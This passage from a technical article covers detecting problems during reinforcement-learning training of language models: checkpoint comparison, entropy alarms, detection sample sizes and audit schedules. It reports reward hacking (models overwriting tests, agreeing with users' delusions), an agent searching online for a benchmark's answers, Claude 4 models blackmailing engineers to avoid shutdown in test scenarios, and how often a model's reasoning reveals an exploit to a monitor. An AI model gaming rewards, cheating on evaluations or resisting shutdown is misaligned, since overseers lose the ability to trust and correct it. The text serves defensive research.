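OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets, though this percentage doesn't show how much higher. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with higher scores for these answers in 16 of them. If either kind of answer were equally likely to score higher in each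 dataset, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would happen about 1% of the time.

Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks invite more playful answers and may also earn higher rewards. Shapira and colleagues derive the same test for weak optimization, but apply it to agreement instead of a word.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. Such growth is easy to overlook when a word starts out rare. For example, users would hardly notice a fivefold rise from 0.01% to 0.05% of answers.

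Use by the public did not grow so evenly. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* lists the changes in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's chart:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

The habit rose 40-fold in one personality and 1.6-fold in the default, so it did not rise in the same proportion in both. The two sets of figures may not conflict, since one tracks samples during training and the other compares two released models on whatever people asked them. But OpenAI's finding about training samples doesn't mean that the habit spread equally to everyone who used ChatGPT.

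### How the habit got into the training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have passed the habit of mentioning goblins from one model to the next. RL rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions them more often. Some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

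After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 used creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored these words and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that tells the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppresses the words but doesn't change the model's weights.

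This is lock-in through data. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers contain a certain tic, and each round of RL triples that rate. Each new model imitates the previous one's answers and starts at the same rate. The first model ends at 0.3% and the second at 0.9%. The rate in the third depends on what the company fixes before training it:

| Fix | Rate before RL | Rate after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 2.7% |
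| Remove the reward | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Filter the data | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Restoring the first model's original checkpoint and training it on the second model's answers would lead back to the first row. Removing the reward before the first round would have prevented the habit, but by the third model the company also has to clean the data.

The loop is plausible, but OpenAI has not published a test that separates its parts. GPT-5.5's habit could have come from the supervised data, the reward, or both. Training a copy on filtered data with the same reward would help distinguish these explanations.

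Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment inspired by the goblins, using supervised fine-tuning on small models. They measured how often answers mentioned goblins under prompts other than the one used in training:

| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|
| Under a distinctive system prompt | 0.4% |
| Under no system prompt | 46.4% |
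| Under no system prompt, then a distinctive one | 68.0% |

Training under a distinctive prompt did little by itself to spread the habit to other prompts. When the model's default style already included the habit, the same training raised its rate under other prompts by more than 20 points. If ChatGPT works similarly, goblins in the general supervised data could have made later Nerdy training spread the habit further. This is a guess, because the experiment used much smaller models and trained them by imitation instead of RL.

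RL can also spread a habit beyond the prompt used in training without such preparation. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems with the test-overwriting flaw, always with a prompt that described an expert programmer. The model hacked in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 41.8% to 54.7% under three others, including one with an instruction not to hack.

The team reduced the spread with a KL penalty that applies only to the model's behavior under its default prompt. In a supervised test, the rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the training prompt still produced them 61.0% of the time. In the RL test, the penalty cut hacking to at most 0.2% under all four prompts. An ordinary KL penalty also eliminated hacking, but its accuracy was about 3 to 5 points lower. That difference is uncertain because each method had three runs, and results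 varied by several points between runs.

### Comparing the reward with independent judges

Neither of OpenAI's accounts shows at which training steps the shift occurred. The company tracked goblin mentions during training but published no step numbers, and it describes GPT-4o's training only in outline. Either habit could have appeared within tens of steps or built up over several rounds of training.

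*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tests a more general way to notice such shifts between checkpoints. The study uses models about the size of GPT-2, trained with PPO or DPO on prompts from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. A learned reward model scored the answers, and two outside judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, rated their helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana compared answers to the same 64 prompts at 30 pairs of successive checkpoints, making 1,920 comparisons, and classified each by the direction in which the reward and the Claude judge's score moved.

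| Learned reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | reward hacking | 127 |
| Down | Down | optimization collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | proxy under-alignment | 122 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | conservative stagnation | 748 |
| Only one of the two changed | | mixed | 724 |

In 75 of the comparisons, the two judges moved in opposite directions. Abahana calls this evaluator gaming and counts these cases separately, so they also appear in the table.

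An answer about tax software is an example of what the method can catch. The earlier checkpoint recommended H&R Block and TurboTax, but the later one invented products called UberTax and LyftTax. The learned reward rose, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Many of the other cases may be noise. If the reward and the judge's rating had changed independently, each of the first four rows would contain about 112 comparisons, and the real counts are close to that. A new answer to the same prompt will sometimes earn a higher reward and a lower rating by chance.

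PPO without a KL penalty had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.5% (37 of 256 comparisons). But it also had more comparisons in which both scores changed, and 31% of those 120 counted as reward hacking. With a KL penalty of 0.03, 34% did (12 of 35). The higher overall rate therefore mostly reflects a model that was changing more, for better or worse. Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the rate to about 11%, but that difference could be chance.

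A team could measure the noise by sampling each checkpoint twice and comparing the two sets of answers. Only hacking above that level would count as evidence of a change.

Abahana also found that in 3 of 12 training setups, the reward rose while the judge's score fell on some individual prompts, but never in the averages over all prompts. This is a good reason to keep the scores for each prompt, but random variation would produce the same pattern.

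A classifier given only data from the earlier checkpoint predicted which prompts would show reward hacking at the next one. It identified 79% of these cases, but only about one in six of its positive predictions was correct. The strongest predictor was a high judge score at the earlier checkpoint, and a low learned reward also raised the predicted risk. Chance would produce this pattern too, because a high score has more room to fall and a low reward has more room to rise. Abahana's random split also let the same prompts appear in both training and test data.

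The runs without a KL penalty saved checkpoints every 200 steps, so they provide no evidence about the first tens of steps.

### What could have caught each case

Comparing the combined reward with independent judges' scores might have caught the GPT-4o update, if the prompts had included users' mistakes and bad plans and the judges had checked whether the answers identified these problems. Judges asked only about helpfulness may like warm, agreeable answers as much as users do, in which case both scores would rise. If the combined reward rose between checkpoints while the score for identifying problems fell, the update would have shown the pattern that Abahana labels reward hacking, which also appears in Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves.

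The same method would probably have missed the goblins. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a judge reading one answer at a time would have little reason to mark it down. The problem was how often goblins appeared, as with the blessings in the rubric-based runs.

The team could have seen this by comparing word frequencies between successive checkpoints. They would give each checkpoint the same prompts, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and list the words whose share of answers had grown most. If a word became more common only under the Nerdy prompt, that might be an intended part of the personality, but a rise without the Nerdy prompt would show that the habit was spreading.

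The number of answers a team needs to detect a rise in a word's use depends on whether it already knows which word to check. Suppose 0.08% of ordinary answers mention goblins at one checkpoint and 0.22% at a later one, the same relative increase as after GPT-5.1. In 10,000 answers from each checkpoint, about 8 and 22 would mention goblins. For a word chosen in advance, chance would produce such a rise less than 1% of the time. But a search through 50,000 words could turn up hundreds of equally convincing rises by chance, and the team would need about 40,000 answers per checkpoint to rule most of them out.

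Under the Nerdy prompt, about 500 answers per checkpoint would be enough, assuming that mentions of goblins were 78 times as common there and grew at the same rate. A team could therefore search for new words in answers where the reward applies, then track those few words in ordinary answers. Someone would still have to read examples to distinguish verbal tics from legitimate uses of words such as "frog".

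Each checkpoint also needs to be compared with the starting model. If the 175% rise had been spread evenly over 20 checkpoints, each would have added only about 5%, too little to notice between consecutive checkpoints. Counting the same words in supervised data before training a new model on it could have revealed the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's examples in time for OpenAI to remove them.

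## When to save, when to raise an alarm and when to go back

Comparing checkpoints helps only if a team saved a checkpoint from before the change and notices the change in time to use it. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it restored a version that was already sycophantic. In October 2026, a group training a research agent described returning to an earlier checkpoint, with a written rule for when to do so.

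### A research agent sent back to step 20

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions about images by searching the web. Each step used 512 attempts, 16 for each of 32 questions, and made two weight updates. A larger model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The agent could use tools for up to 25 turns per attempt at first, 50 from step 6 and 75 from step 16.

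After step 20, entropy fell sharply while reward and validation accuracy stopped improving. The team restored the policy and optimizer from the step-20 checkpoint, then raised the entropy bonus coefficient to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the resumed run, entropy eventually recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation accuracy ended higher than in the original run. At step 25, it was 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of visual web research.

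The rule compares the latest window of updates with the window just before it:

$$H_{\text{now}}\le H_{\text{before}}-h\quad\text{and}\quad -s\le a_{\text{now}}-a_{\text{before}}\le s$$

Here $H$ is average entropy in a window, $a$ is the average answer score, and $h$ and $s$ are tolerances. The alarm goes off when, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by at least $h$ and the score has stayed flat. The score leaves out the bonuses and penalties for search behavior, so changes in them can't be mistaken for progress. The paper gives no values for the window, the tolerances or the number of checks.

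Those choices determine how late the alarm is. Suppose a team checks once per step, with a five-step window and an entropy tolerance of 0.05, and raises the alarm after three checks in a row exceed the tolerance. Entropy is steady at 0.40 until step 20, then falls by 0.03 per step, while the score stays flat. Compared with its value five steps earlier, the five-step average is down by 0.036 at step 23, 0.060 at step 24, 0.090 at step 25 and 0.114 at step 26. The alarm goes off at step 26, when entropy has fallen to 0.22.

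It is harder to judge whether the score is flat. If average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, two five-step averages, each covering 160 questions, differ by about 3 points through chance alone, so a real gain of 2 points would often look like no gain.

Fixed limits are simpler. Verma suggests setting them before the run and stepping in when entropy has been below 0.10 for about ten steps or when KL divergence passes about 0.5. Verma says metrics like these usually give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. But the entropy limit would have been too slow for Verma's own coding agent, whose entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. If the decline was linear, entropy crossed 0.10 near step 25, and the alarm would have come near step 35, after the collapse.

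### What the rescue does and doesn't show

Tai and colleagues started both branches from the same checkpoint, so the difference between them comes from the new settings or from chance. Because they ran each branch once and changed two settings together, the experiment doesn't show which setting helped. It also doesn't show that going back was necessary, because they didn't try the new settings on the collapsed model.

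The number of turns may explain some of the gain. The paper notes that the 42.3% result allowed up to 75 turns, and the same model scored 35.7% with 50. If the original branch had fewer turns in validation, it was at a disadvantage.

The team argues against using an entropy bonus from the start but doesn't test one. It reasons that early training already explores a lot, so more pressure to explore could interfere with building on new successes, and that the right amount of pressure changes during a run. The second reason equally supports the adjustable bonus of He and colleagues, which needs no rollback. In He and colleagues' mathematics runs, a fixed coefficient of 0.0005, a tenth of the team's, eventually made entropy rise sharply. The team's five resumed steps are too few to rule out the same rise in the research agent.

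Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a way to correct entropy without discarding any steps. Xiaomi starts with the same clip limits for rewarded and penalized tokens. When entropy is too low, it widens the limits for rewarded tokens and narrows those for penalized ones. It does the opposite when entropy is too high.

### How many answers reveal a rare behavior

Entropy and reward are poor indicators of how an agent got its answers. Tai and colleagues print excerpts from an attempt at training step 16, in which the agent had to count the life rings beside a hotel pool. Partway through, it began searching GitHub and Hugging Face for a benchmark that might contain the question, with the stated goal of retrieving the answer. Its final answer was correct, though the excerpts don't show that these searches helped. Only a person or a detector reading the attempt would notice that the agent had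 looked for the benchmark.

If a behavior occurs in a share $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behavior appears in 0.5% of answers, sampling 256 answers gives a 72% chance of detecting it at least once, and sampling 600 gives a 95% chance. These figures assume a detector that never misses, which is unrealistic for a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

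In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on rewards with known flaws and measured how often its reasoning mentioned the exploit. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. Among checkpoints that hacked most often, the reasoning revealed the strategy in about 45% of hacked answers according to one judge, and in an estimated 75% according to another. In a word puzzle, the figure was about 1% for models that hacked often. If a monitor catches a behavior only when the reasoning reveals it, a 45% rate lowers the chance of catching a behavior that occurs in 0.5% of answers from 72% to 44% in a sample of 256. A 95% chance of catching it then requires about 1,330 answers, or about 60,000 if the reasoning reveals it only 1% of the time.

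The chance of catching a rare behavior also depends on how many different prompts are used. Suppose the behavior occurs on only one prompt in 20, in 10% of the answers to it, which is again 0.5% overall. A batch of 16 prompts with 16 answers each then has a 49% chance of containing it. With 256 different prompts and one answer each, the chance is back to 72%. Ordinary GRPO batches are therefore worse at finding rare behaviors than their size suggests, and a separate test with one answer per prompt is more efficient.

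Seeing a behavior once is a weak reason to stop a run. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a 92% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 256. A team should read the flagged answers, then base the alarm on a count.

For example, suppose the starting model shows a behavior in 0.5% of answers, or about 3 in 600. An alarm set at 8 or more such answers in 600 would go off by chance in about 1% of tests. Over 20 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in five. Requiring two such results in a row reduces that chance to about 0.3%. If the true rate rises to 2%, each test has about a 91% chance of reaching 8.

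### How often to save

In Xu's video experiment, the model became less sensitive to frame order between steps 16 and 24. The last usable checkpoint depends on how often checkpoints are saved. The last column is based on 112 GB per checkpoint, the size of a full checkpoint for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Saved every | Last checkpoint before the rise | Steps to repeat if stopped at 24 | Storage for 100 steps |
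|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 16 | 8 | 5.6 TB |
| 5 steps | 15 | 9 | 2.2 TB |
| 10 steps | 10 | 14 | 1.1 TB |
| 20 steps | starting model | 24 | 0.56 TB |
| 50 steps | starting model | 24 | 0.22 TB |

Saving a checkpoint every 20 steps is no better here than saving one every 50, because step 20 falls in the middle of the rise. Saving every 2 steps instead of every 5 would more than double the storage to avoid one step of repeated work.

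The 112 GB come from 14 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit weights take 2 bytes, the optimizer's 32-bit copy takes 4, and Adam's two running averages take 4 each. For 8 billion parameters, that is 16 + 32 + 64 GB. A team can cut this to 96 GB by leaving out the 16-bit weights, which it can recreate by rounding the 32-bit copy. Keeping only the 16-bit weights takes 16 GB and is enough for later tests, but it loses the optimizer state and, as Lin and colleagues found, some learning that has not yet shown up in the answers.

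Biddulph and Carroll saved a checkpoint every 2, 5 or 10 steps depending on the task, with shorter intervals where the model tended to converge suddenly. Frequent saving took little storage because they trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. To choose checkpoints for analysis, they started with the earliest and then kept each one whose reward was at least 0.05 higher than that of the last one kept. They always included the checkpoint with the highest reward.

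A team could use the same rule to decide when to save during a run, since it saves the most checkpoints when the reward is changing fastest. But it saves none while the reward is flat, and a flat reward is one of the two signs that together suggest entropy collapse. The rule therefore works better as an addition to saving at a fixed interval.

Saving also takes time. In one of Verma's runs, a save lengthened a step from about 735 to 965 seconds. At that rate, saving every five steps would slow training by about 6%. Verma measured network storage at about 50 MB per second, so writing 112 GB takes 37 minutes. Verma therefore writes to a fast local disk and copies the files to the network in the background.

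Deleting old checkpoints too early can leave no good checkpoint to go back to. Checkpoints once filled the disk and crashed a run near step 80, so Verma recommends keeping only the latest two. That is enough to recover from a crash but conflicts with Verma's own ten-step entropy alarm. If entropy falls below the limit at step 31, the alarm goes off at step 40. With a save every five steps, the remaining checkpoints are from steps 35 and 40, when entropy was already too low.

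A compromise is to keep full checkpoints for about the last 25 steps and only the 16-bit weights from older checkpoints. At step 100, that means six full checkpoints and 14 weights-only ones, which take up about 0.9 TB in total.

### Audits during training

Xiaomi looked for cheating before and during the training of MiMo-V2.6. In early coding runs, the model copied published fixes, for example by installing a newer release of the program it was supposed to repair. Before the final runs, another agent searched the training environments for such leaks and Xiaomi closed them, repeating the process until the agent found no more.

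During training, Xiaomi regularly audited attempts offline. A grader also examined coding attempts and set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the program calculated advantages. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both the 310-billion-parameter model and the model with about a trillion parameters.

With 25,088 attempts per step, a 2% rate would still mean about 500 confirmed hacks per step. Any hack the grader missed kept its reward, so a low count could mean either that the model rarely cheated or that its cheating became harder to confirm. An independent check of a few hundred unflagged attempts would help to tell which. Grading took 12.7% of the larger model's RL budget, though this included comparing the quality of the code.

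Anthropic looked at behavior more broadly in its first detailed alignment assessment, published in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025). The company tested snapshots throughout fine-tuning and concluded that none showed significant signs of systematic deception or of hiding capabilities (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

The tests found that models often obeyed system prompts that asked for harmful behavior. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *notes on claude 4 system card*, Anthropic investigated and discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic didn't think this was the sole cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to reduce the problem.

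In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later attributed this largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included no examples of a model using tools as an agent.

They also found that a test can become less useful as an alarm if a team trains the model on similar scenarios. Training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave well in scenarios that closely resembled the tests lowered misalignment from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples explained the ethical reasoning. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, matched the improvement on the tests and did better in the audit. A team should therefore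 keep some tests that it uses neither for training nor for choosing training data.

### Why the same problem comes back

Going back to a checkpoint restores the earlier model but doesn't change the reward, data or settings that produced the problem. Suppose the odds of a habit grow by 25% per step. Going back five steps divides the odds by about three, but five more steps of the same training bring them back to where they were. Unless the team changes the training, going back only delays the habit by the number of steps it reversed.

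Repeated runs support this. In Xu's second video run, which used a different random seed, the model again ignored frame order more often over the same steps. In the LeetCode experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model learned to overwrite the tests in every observed run with the original setup. Restarting without changes makes more sense if the cause was a hardware fault, or if the behavior is so rare that the model may never discover it in another run.

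Xiaomi found the cause of one early shift by restoring only part of the model. MiMo-V2.6 consists of many "experts", and a small component called the router selects which of them process each token. In an early run of the larger model, the share of nearly unused experts in one layer rose from 0.5% to 22% over the first 20 steps. Xiaomi put only the router's original weights back into the step-20 model. The experts were again used almost as evenly as before, and benchmark scores did not change, so changes to the router had caused the imbalance. Xiaomi then froze the router during RL, and the share stayed near 1%.

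Some problems exist before RL begins, so going back to an earlier checkpoint in the RL run won't remove them. When Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on a smaller Claude model, alignment improved during the run even without their new training data. They take this as evidence that RL had not caused the blackmail. If they are right, going back to an earlier RL step would not have removed it, and the model needed different safety data.

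Restarting can also weaken a test. Suppose a test catches a bad run 80% of the time and the team restarts five times without fixing the cause. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the five bad runs passes is 67%. The team would then continue with a bad run recorded as passing.

### What a false alarm costs

From step 6 on, Tai and colleagues' agent spent an average of 25.3 minutes per step generating attempts. Repeating five steps therefore takes about two hours on 16 GPUs, not counting weight updates or the time people spend investigating. That is little time compared with a long run that learns nothing, but it adds up if alarms are frequent.

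A bigger drawback of rolling back is that it can discard a good change, like Qwen3-0.6B's shorter direct answers, or one that would have corrected itself. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), three speech-language models collapsed early in fine-tuning but were already recovering by step 10. A team that rolled back at the worst point would have concluded that its settings did not work.

Alignment tests on unfinished models are especially prone to false alarms. Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes models partway through fine-tuning as erratic and easily tipped into behavior that has little to do with the intended character. Bowman writes that someone looking for bad behavior in them will "find everything and nothing". A bad result from one snapshot is therefore a reason to test the next one and look for gaps in the data, as Anthropic did, before discarding any training.

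Restarting can set off another alarm. In systems like Xiaomi's, which generate answers while the model trains, short answers finish first after a restart and are overrepresented in the first batch, so mean length looks lower than it is. Measuring length on a fixed set of prompts avoids this.

### A schedule for the first hundred steps

The schedule below is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 256 answers and one weight update per step. It has not been tested as a whole. The last column shows which parts rest on experiments and which are inference.

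| When | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Run all tests twice on the starting model to measure noise, and write down the alarm limits | Inference; setting limits in advance is Verma's practice |
| Every step | Log each answer's reward and log-probability, entropy, KL divergence and the share of unanimous groups | Experiments link these to collapse, but the right limits vary by run |
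| Every step | Log the length of correct and wrong answers, the share cut off and the share in each format | Experiments on length collapse and format shifts |
| Every step | Run complete tests, hidden from the model, on 100 answers | Experiments show the two scores diverging; the sample size is inference |
| Every 5 steps | Save a full checkpoint | Inference from the timing of Xu's run |
| Every 5 steps | Collect one answer to each of 600 fixed prompts, then measure accuracy, named behaviors and variety | Calculation above; the interval is inference |
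| Every 20 steps | Run alignment scenarios, read attempts and compare word counts with the starting model | Company practice; the interval is inference |

The per-answer log requires almost no extra computation. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training already computes the rewards and log-probabilities, so a team only has to store them. It also evaluates each checkpoint using a window of steps leading up to it, so one lucky or unlucky batch matters less.

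Variety has to be measured separately. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when a model's output narrows to a few high-scoring answers, each one still looks good, so scoring answers individually can't detect the loss of variety. A small subset of the fixed prompts therefore needs several answers per prompt.

These signals would justify a pause:

| Signal | Basis |
|---|---|
| Entropy falls while the outcome score stays flat, for three checks in a row | One experiment, by Tai and colleagues; the number of checks is inference |
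| The training reward rises while the pass rate on hidden tests falls, over ten steps | Experiments on coding runs; the window is inference |
| Correct answers become half as long and accuracy on other problems falls | Experiments on length collapse; the limit is inference |
| At least 8 of 600 answers show an unwanted behavior that started at 0.5%, in two tests in a row | Calculation, assuming an accurate detector |

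When a team confirms even a single exploit, it should fix the grader at once, because the exploit will keep earning reward. The team needs to go back to an earlier checkpoint only if the exploit has already become more common.

After a pause, the team should repeat the test on fresh answers. If the problem is still there, the team can run a binary search over the saved checkpoints. If the behavior rose only once and checkpoints were saved every five steps up to step 40, three tests are enough to find the last clean checkpoint or show that all eight are affected. The team then looks for the cause and resumes from the last clean checkpoint with one thing changed. Xu's results suggest that a correction may work better before or during the rise than after it, but they come from single runs.

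If the budget allows, a second branch should resume from the same checkpoint with nothing changed. If the problem returns only in the unchanged branch, the fix probably worked. If it returns in neither, the alarm may have been a fluke. Ten steps of a second branch would have taken Tai and colleagues about four hours of generation.

The intervals depend on how much each step changes the model. A run with 16 updates per sampling round, like *DAPO*'s, may need a checkpoint every round, while one with a very low learning rate, like Phi-4-reasoning-plus's, could need them less often. The tests should continue after step 100, at wider intervals, because the LeetCode runs began hacking at about steps 80 to 100, and in two of the rubric-based runs self-praise became dominant only after step 450.
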